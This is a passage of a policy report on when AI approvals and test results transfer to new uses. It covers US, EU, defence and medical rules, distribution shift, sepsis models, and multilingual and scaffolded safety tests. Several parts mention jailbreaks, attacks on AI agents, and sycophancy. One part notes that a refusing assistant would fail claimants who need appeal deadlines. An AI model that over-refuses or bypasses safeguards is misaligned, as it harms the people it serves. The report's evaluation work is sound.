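### NIST's control overlays for AI

FedRAMP's categories determine when an agency hears about a change, but not which safeguards an AI assistant needs once it can open files or send email. NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, applies to all kinds of systems, and NIST is working on overlays for AI systems that could help. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and supplementary guidance, made by adapting one of the standard baselines. An overlay for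 AI agents could, for example, specify the access limits and logging that suit a model with tools.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is the project's official page. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It proposes five overlays:

- generative AI assistants
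- predictive AI
- single AI agents
- systems of several agents
- AI developers

The original drafting assistant would fit the first of these. The version with file search and email would probably fit the overlay for single agents.

As of early December 2026, NIST's project page listed no public draft of any of the five overlays. NIST had aimed to release the first in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The most recent overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January 2026, released for discussion at a workshop (NIST, 2026). It covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, so it is little help with an assistant that writes letters.

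On November 9, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce them, with comments due by December 18. Two agencies could use its terms to compare the attacks they have tested for, but the draft does not require any controls, and an agency could not cite it as evidence that a system is secure.

The overlays therefore do not yet fill the gap. Finished versions would help most with security, because a shared list of controls for agents would let a second official quickly see what the first had left out. They would help less with safety, because NIST focuses them on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they may not cover harmful or inaccurate answers from a secure system. Organizations will also be free to choose which of NIST's suggestions to adopt, so two agencies using the agent overlay could still end up with different controls.

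The appendix to DoD's guide is a partial substitute in the meantime. It lists controls for models and infrastructure but sorts them by stage of development rather than by what the model can do. An agency that gives its assistant an email tool would have to work out for itself which controls that tool requires.

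## Safety approvals that hold only for a stated use

Under FedRAMP's rules, the seriousness of a change depends mainly on what happens to federal data. Safety regulators, by contrast, usually approve a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions, so an organization that uses it for another purpose may need a new assessment even if the software is unchanged.

### High-impact AI in US civilian agencies

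Civilian agencies follow OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and were still applying it in autumn 2026. It does not cover national security systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a policy for those systems that matches M-25-21 where appropriate.

Under OMB memo M-25-21, an official accepts the risk of a particular use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact when they meet this test, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions about benefits. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the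 official.

Before a high-impact use begins, the agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in practice. It must also write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, the quality of its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the AI, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it.

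OMB keeps this signature separate from the ATO, and neither replaces the other. An agency can therefore have a valid ATO for an assistant but still lack approval to use the assistant to decide anyone's benefits.

An old assessment no longer covers an AI application after a "significant modification". OMB defines this as a change to the application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition includes a significant change of context, scope or intended purpose. Each impact assessment must describe the reassessment that will follow such a change. An official can apply the same test to any inherited report by asking whether it would mislead someone who relied on it in the new setting.

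OMB also tells agencies to reuse one another's data, models, code and assessments of AI performance. Where possible, agencies should streamline approvals for uses with closely related deployment contexts and substantially similar risks. For example, two offices that use the same tool to sort the same kind of form could reasonably share most of their testing. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can test it by sending it questions, or by having the vendor run test data and return the results.

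An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific application if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on that system and context, certify it every year and reassess it if the context changes significantly. Another agency that adopts the same software therefore cannot rely on the waiver. Small pilots certified by the chief AI officer are exempt from the minimum practices, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

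### How agencies decide what is high-impact

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop their high-impact uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs recorded its practices for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy reclassified Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 as not high-impact, which exempted both from the requirements. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later called for better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

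Energy's reclassification may well be right for how most of its staff use Copilot, but a single inventory entry for a general assistant covers everything staff do with it. A classification that is correct for drafting emails would be wrong if an employee started using the same tool to rank grant applications.

Agencies have a lot of room to interpret the phrase "principal basis." In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed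 the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can heavily influence an outcome without making the decision.

Whether OPM's reasoning holds in a given office depends on how independent the review is. A reviewer who reads every application in full may reach their own view, but that is unlikely if they have two hundred AI summaries to get through in one afternoon. An agency could find out by testing how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, but M-25-21 no longer requires that test once the agency classifies the tool as not high-impact.

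The pressure to reuse models is also growing. Under a Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026, the department is to share its custom AI models and code across government. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that another part of the department could use a model reviewed for one mission for a different one, where the privacy and civil rights analysis might be entirely different. The directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's own waiver conditions should still apply to high-impact uses.

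### Autonomous weapons

The rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump ordered the department to update it by early September 2026. A program office should confirm which version is current before relying on the 2023 wording.

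The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon's classification depends partly on how the military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If commanders dropped that step, the drones would become autonomous weapons without any change to their hardware.

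Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, in addition to ordinary weapons testing and legal review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt from the senior reviews. The deputy secretary can also waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

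A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if the differences fundamentally change how the weapon functions or how forces use it. These can include differences in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and likely enemy countermeasures. Suppose officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks radar transmitters in open desert. Using it over a city, where a hospital may stand next to a transmitter, would change its operating environment even if its software stayed the same.

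After the initial operational tests, the developer must check that any further change, however small, has not degraded critical safety features. The developer does this by repeating earlier tests on the changed system, known as regression testing, and separately testing any new operating state. If the weapon's behaviour changes because it has learned from new data, it must be tested again. Earlier results can guide the new tests and support claims unaffected by the change, but they cannot replace a senior review that the new use requires.

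The gap in definitions that troubles lawyers could also mean that an approval for a semi-autonomous weapon stops covering a mission partway through. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether an operator has still "selected" them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has asked how the department will prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies if it revises the policy so quickly.

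### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider is the organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body.

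The assessment covers the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. Article 3 bases this purpose on the provider's instructions, technical documentation, sales materials and public statements, so a company that advertises a chatbot for assessing benefit claims cannot easily avoid responsibility by calling it a general assistant in the manual.

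Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

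Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. A deployer also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. In both cases, the deployer takes on the assessment and documentation duties that the original provider would otherwise have had.

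The original provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A public agency that ignores such a restriction could become responsible for an assessment without access to the evidence needed to complete it. The agency should settle access to that evidence in its contract before changing the system's use.

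Some evidence from an earlier use can carry over to a new one. A public body that deploys a high-risk system must usually assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 of the EU AI Act lets it rely on an earlier assessment for a similar case, but it must update anything that has changed. Its conformity assessment can also draw on the original provider's tests if they support claims about the new purpose.

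Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act that year to delay them. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

US medical device law also ties approval to an intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for a stated purpose and stated "indications", which describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. Suppose the FDA has cleared software that marks suspected bleeding on adults' brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The clearance does not cover marketing the same software to diagnose bleeding without a radiologist.

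Many medical devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), which allows a limited kind of transfer. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer can then rely partly on what is known about the older device.

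For a device cleared this way, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change meets this standard and records its reasoning. More dangerous devices go through premarket approval, where manufacturers generally need an approved supplement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

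These rules would be awkward for software that improves with every batch of data. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that makes a change within the plan does not need a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for the following:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
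- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control them

In the brain-scan example, the plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software every six months on new adult scans. Each new version might have to find at least as many bleeds as the current one on a fixed test set, without exceeding a stated rate of false alarms. If a version failed, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The FDA generally expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to remove the radiologist.

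Congress also requires any other manufacturer claiming equivalence to compare its device with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, small planned changes in one product could become the starting point for larger changes in the next.

The FDA does not review every new use or setting for a device, so checking them falls largely to the people who use it. A doctor may generally use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine. A hospital also does not need a new clearance to install the software, even though the software's accuracy may differ between hospitals.

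### Setting the conditions for a general-purpose model

Developers of automated vehicles state the conditions of a safety claim more explicitly, using an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's domain might be limited to mapped city streets at speeds below 40 miles per hour, without heavy fog. A million safe miles in that domain would be weak evidence about motorways in snow, so the developer needs new evidence before expanding the domain to include them.

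An agency can set such a domain for the system it deploys, even if the underlying general-purpose model has none. It could limit the drafting assistant to routine English letters written from notes that staff supply, give it no tools, and have an editor read every draft. The safety claim would then cover only those conditions. A claim that the model itself is safe in general still deserves distrust, because people can ask it about almost anything and nobody could list all the conditions it will meet.

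Software can enforce some limits on an approved use more reliably than others. It can reliably block access to a database or stop the assistant from sending email, but it has more trouble recognizing that a letter about parking permits has turned into advice about immigration law. Where software cannot enforce a limit, the agency has to rely on staff to follow it, and should test what happens when they don't.

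### The rules compared

| Rules | What approval covers | What ends its coverage | Who must act | What evidence may carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | A particular high-impact use | A change that makes earlier evaluations misleading, including a new purpose | The agency using the AI | Performance assessments from closely related uses |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An autonomous weapon for stated missions, environments and targets | A difference that fundamentally changes its function or use | The military sponsor, then senior officials | Tests of features the change did not affect |
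| EU AI Act | A high-risk system for its intended purpose | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The provider, or a deployer that becomes one | The original provider's documentation; rights assessments from similar cases |
| US device rules | A device for its intended use and indications | A major change of use, or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, then the FDA | Evidence on an equivalent device; changes made under an approved plan |

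### A chatbot that screens benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency lets staff use a general chatbot to summarize policy documents. A manager now wants the chatbot to read disability claims and label each one "likely eligible", "likely ineligible" or "needs more evidence". A caseworker will still make the final decision.

In the United States, M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. An agency that uses AI to label claims therefore has to establish how much the label influences the caseworker. If caseworkers read every file in full before seeing the label, the agency might argue that they decide independently, and it could borrow reasoning from OPM's advice on hiring. That argument is weak if claims marked "likely ineligible" go into a queue where caseworkers have five minutes for each.

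If the use is high-impact, the agency needs tests on realistic claims, an impact assessment, an independent review and a signature accepting the risk. Suppose the chatbot labels 3 percent of 6,000 valid claims, or 180, "likely ineligible". If caseworkers catch two-thirds of these errors, 60 people still lose a benefit they should receive. The agency can't estimate either rate from the chatbot's record at summarizing policy documents, so it has to test both the labels and how caseworkers respond to them.

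The agency's authorizing official would separately have to decide whether the existing ATO covers the claim files. The agency could start with a small certified pilot, but a successful pilot would not exempt the full service from the minimum practices.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. If the vendor had not offered the chatbot for this purpose, the agency would become its provider under Article 25 by changing what it is used for. The agency would then have to carry out the conformity assessment, prepare the technical documentation and register the system. As the deployer, it would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

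The caseworker's role would probably matter less in the EU than in the United States. The Act exempts some systems on the list that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's health or economic situation. A tool that judges disability claims very likely does this. The same chatbot, with the same careful caseworkers, could therefore fall outside the American high-impact category and still be high-risk in the EU.

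An EU agency that launched the tool today would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, though data protection law would already apply. A system in use before December 2, 2027 generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they change nothing.

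## When the data and the users change

A change in use is often smaller than going from summarizing policy documents to screening disability claims. For example, two offices may use the same assistant for the same kind of letter but receive different proportions of easy and difficult cases. The second office can sometimes calculate its error rate from the first office's results, depending on what has changed.

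### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outcomes in a system's tests and those that occur in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts these shifts into three kinds by what stays the same.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input does not. For example, an office that uses an AI assistant to draft letters about overpayments might start to receive more cases involving foreign pensions, while the rules for those cases stay the same.

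In a prior probability shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. Suppose a tool catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. At an agency where 1,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 900 of them along with 450 honest claims, so two-thirds of its flags are correct. At a second agency, where only 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 90 of them and 495 honest claims, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. The overall error rate is slightly lower at the second agency, 5.05 percent compared with 5.5 percent at the first. An official who compared only these rates would think the tool worked better at the second agency, where investigators would spend most of their time on honest people.

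In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moved threshold. If a benefit's income limit drops from $2,000 a month to $1,800, a claimant who earns $1,900 is no longer eligible, even though nothing on the claim form has changed.

### Calculating the new error rate

When only the proportions of familiar case types change, an agency can reweight the old results:

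**E = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ**

Here E is the new error rate, q is each type's share of the new cases, and e is the system's error rate on that type. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this situation a sub-population shift.

Suppose the drafting assistant makes an error in 1 percent of routine cases and 10 percent of unusual ones. The first agency's cases are 95 percent routine, and the second's are 60 percent routine.

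| Case type | Error rate | Share at first agency | Adds to error | Share at second agency | Adds to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 95% | 0.95% | 60% | 0.60% |
| Unusual | 10% | 5% | 0.50% | 40% | 4.00% |
| All cases | | 100% | 1.45% | 100% | 4.60% |

The error rate more than triples, although nobody has changed the model. The second agency should expect about 460 errors in 10,000 letters, compared with 145 at the first.

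The second agency can do this calculation only if the first agency recorded its results by case type. An assistant that makes errors in 1.45 percent of both routine and unusual cases could also produce the overall rate of 1.45 percent, and it would do equally well at both agencies. An official who inherits a test report should therefore ask for error rates by case type. They should also ask how many cases of each type were tested, since a test of 1,000 typical letters at the first agency would include only about 50 unusual ones.

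The case types also have to mean the same thing at both agencies. If "unusual" cases mostly involve foreign pensions at one agency and disputed custody at the other, the 10 percent error rate may not apply to both.

### Where the calculation fails

Reweighting cannot give an error rate for a type of case nobody has tested. Suppose the second agency's cases are 50 percent routine, 30 percent unusual and 20 percent in a category the first agency never handled. The first two types contribute 3.5 percentage points of error. The untested cases could contribute from zero to 20 points, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 23.5 percent. If the agency can't accept the top of that range, it has to test the new category or not use the assistant for it.

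The calculation also fails when the correct answer changes. Suppose lawmakers cut the deadline for an appeal from sixty days to thirty, and the assistant keeps writing "sixty". The mix of cases is the same, so the formula still gives 1.45 percent. But if a tenth of all letters state the deadline, the true error rate is now at least 10 percent.

The correct answer can also differ between two places because the system's input leaves out something important. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. The researchers deliberately left education out of the data. The model was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia but only 61 percent accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Two people with identical records could have different chances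 of having a job in the two states, because the records did not show their education. When the researchers added education and trained a new model on West Virginia data, it was 70 percent accurate in Maryland.

Their method helps distinguish this problem from a change in the mix of cases. They train a second model to predict which state a record comes from. Records it cannot place confidently are common to both states, and they compare the first model's errors on those records in each state. A difference suggests that the relation between input and outcome has changed. They attribute the rest of the drop in performance to a larger share of difficult but familiar cases, or to cases that were rare or absent in training. An agency could apply the same method to an inherited system, but it would need some of its own cases with known correct answers.

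The distinction affects what an agency should do next. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and its accuracy on the general population was 66 percent. They had to add data on older people to raise it to 73 percent. When the training data included older people but too few of them, giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent without new data.

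Government records seem especially prone to missing information of this kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes in tabular data because variables are missing, while people tend to label images consistently. Its test collection has 7,650 shifts between places, drawn from datasets on income, mobility and public insurance coverage.

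*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a shift in inputs does not by itself show what caused it. If a benefits agency suddenly receives more claims with no income recorded, more claimants may be out of work, or a web form may have stopped saving the field. Correct answers for recent cases are also often late or incomplete. The agency may learn that a decision was wrong only when an appeal succeeds months later.

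### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what happens when an organization adopts a predictive system that someone else tested. In 2018, Epic, which sells health record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

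Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model issued alerts for 18 percent of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Patients flagged by an alert had a 12 percent chance of having sepsis.

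Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two groups defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would have had an accurate measure of something other than what it wanted to know. Because the patients and the definition both differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

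The mix of patients probably mattered too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the model's AUROC at nine hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance, at the two hospitals where about 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0 and 4.8 percent.

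### Where performance carried over

Some of Epic's other tools did about as well elsewhere as the company reported. Patel and colleagues combined the results of 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's figures with the combined results for the five tools that more than one study tested.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC elsewhere | Range across sites |
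|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death within the period the tool covers | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration tool's average score barely changed in new settings. At the University of Michigan, it scored 0.80 both for patients with COVID and for other inpatients. But another study, of 500 COVID patients, found a score of only 0.63, so even when the average across hospitals is good, a particular hospital can't be sure of its own result. The averages may also be too favourable because, as Patel and colleagues note, researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

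Even a tool that ranks patients well may need a different cut-off at each site. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of Epic's sepsis model released in 2022 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the old version at every site.

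To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. At the thresholds that caught 60 percent, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

This success is limited evidence for reuse. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so the results do not show how well an unadjusted copy would perform. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the study provides no evidence that the model can give early warnings for them.

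The scoring method can also change the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at one medical center, the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted separately. A nurse who has to respond to each alert needs to know how reliable individual predictions are.

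None of these tools is a language model, so their scores cannot predict how often a drafting assistant will make mistakes. But they show that a vendor's performance figure can be accurate at one site but not at another, and that an agency should set its own cut-off for any system that scores or ranks cases.

### The same answer for a different user

The right answer from a language model can depend on facts about the user that are missing from the prompt. *Safe for Whom?* measured how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. The researchers put 48 questions, based on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once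 with one.

When rated without a profile, the responses averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same responses averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For people with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, too strict for this group.

The missing information changed which answer was right, as in the Maryland example. Repaying a benefit overpayment in three instalments may suit a person with savings but leave another unable to pay rent. If most of the first agency's recipients had savings, its testers could have correctly rated a letter suggesting that plan as safe.

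The researchers then tested whether users could solve the problem by disclosing more. They added one, three or five facts about the person to each prompt. With more facts, the average for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below the rating without a profile. Results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists mostly overlapped.

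The exact scores deserve little weight. The researchers did not check the judging model against human experts, and each theme had only three profiles for each level of vulnerability. All three companies have since released newer models, which may ask more questions before giving advice. Some assistants now also remember earlier conversations, which the study did not test. The finding that a rater needs to know about the user is more likely to last, because even a better model cannot make one piece of advice suit everyone equally well.

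An agency can give its raters profiles of the people it serves and record the results for each group. If the mix of people changed, it could then reweight those results to match. Ratings made without profiles cannot be reweighted this way, however many there are.

### Other languages and specialist subjects

Studies of whether safeguards hold in other languages have produced mixed results, partly because they tested different models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety bodies jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The share of acceptable responses in other languages was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili,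 at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

The test used small models that are now old, and the published figures come from a single run in each language. Its finding about automated judging may be more useful to an agency today. The scoring model's judgments differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses. The most common reason was that it had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. An agency that tests in a new language should have fluent speakers check a sample of the scores.

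*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found much larger inconsistencies across 12 South Asian languages. The same prompt received matching safety judgments across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. This low rate may not mean that responses were often unsafe. If a match requires all 12 languages to agree, a model that responded safely 85 percent of the time in each language, independently, would match on only about 14 percent of prompts. For an agency that serves Tamil speakers, the rate of safe responses in Tamil is more useful than the rate of agreement.

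Newer models show smaller gaps between languages on average. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Each response scored 1 point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and none for full compliance. For the 12 models that produced their own responses, the average score across all four languages was about 0.03 lower than in English. Three models scored slightly higher across all four than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four. Because the 0.53 includes English, the model's average in the other three languages was about 0.49.

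The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language, but only because filters in the companies' online services blocked every request before it reached the model. An agency that used either model through a service with different filters could not rely on these scores, because they are evidence about the original filters.

Changing the language can also make a model more cautious. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of the same harmful requests in English and Korean, and set some of them in both the United States and South Korea to separate the effect of language from that of setting. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, generally gave less harmful information in Korean. When the researchers removed the jailbreak tactics from the requests, the effect shrank for closed models and reversed for open-source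 ones. An agency therefore cannot assume that translating a service will make it safer or less safe. A model that is more cautious in Korean might also refuse more legitimate requests, so the agency should test ordinary questions as well as harmful ones.

Scores can vary more across specialist subjects than across languages. In Naphade and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall but only 0.42 on requests for advice in heavily regulated industries. Several other models scored below 0.10 on those requests. An agency that mainly gives such advice would learn little from the overall score.

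The agency may not be able to answer its question even with the score for that category, because the test counts a refusal as the safe response. Refusing to give legal advice may be sensible for a general chatbot, but a benefits office has to tell people how long they have to appeal, and an assistant that refused would fail them. The office needs its own set of questions, with correct answers under current law. A model that looks unsafe on the public test could still do well on the office's questions.

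## When the instructions, scaffold or tools change

Even if the users and data stay the same, an agency might rewrite its assistant's system prompt, add a scaffold that divides long case files among several copies of the model, or connect the model to email. Some of these changes barely affect a model's average safety score, but chat tests are weak evidence of what a model does once it can call tools.

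### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The 2,617 questions came from four sets of existing tests. These measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes), and whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that only sound harmful. After excluding faulty records, Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses.

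In the direct setup, the model answered in a single call. The scaffolds worked as follows:

- In a reasoning loop known as ReAct, the model could take up to five steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer for bias, errors and similar problems, and the first copy could then revise it once.
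- In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate "workers" (further calls to the same model) answered them, and a last call combined their answers.

On average, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 percent for the reasoning loop, 75.0 percent for the critic and 68.6 percent for map-reduce. The reasoning loop and the critic stayed within 2 points of the direct setup, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as practically equivalent. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than the direct setup, which is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

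The table shows each model's direct score and how many points each scaffold added or removed. Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy test.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
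| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
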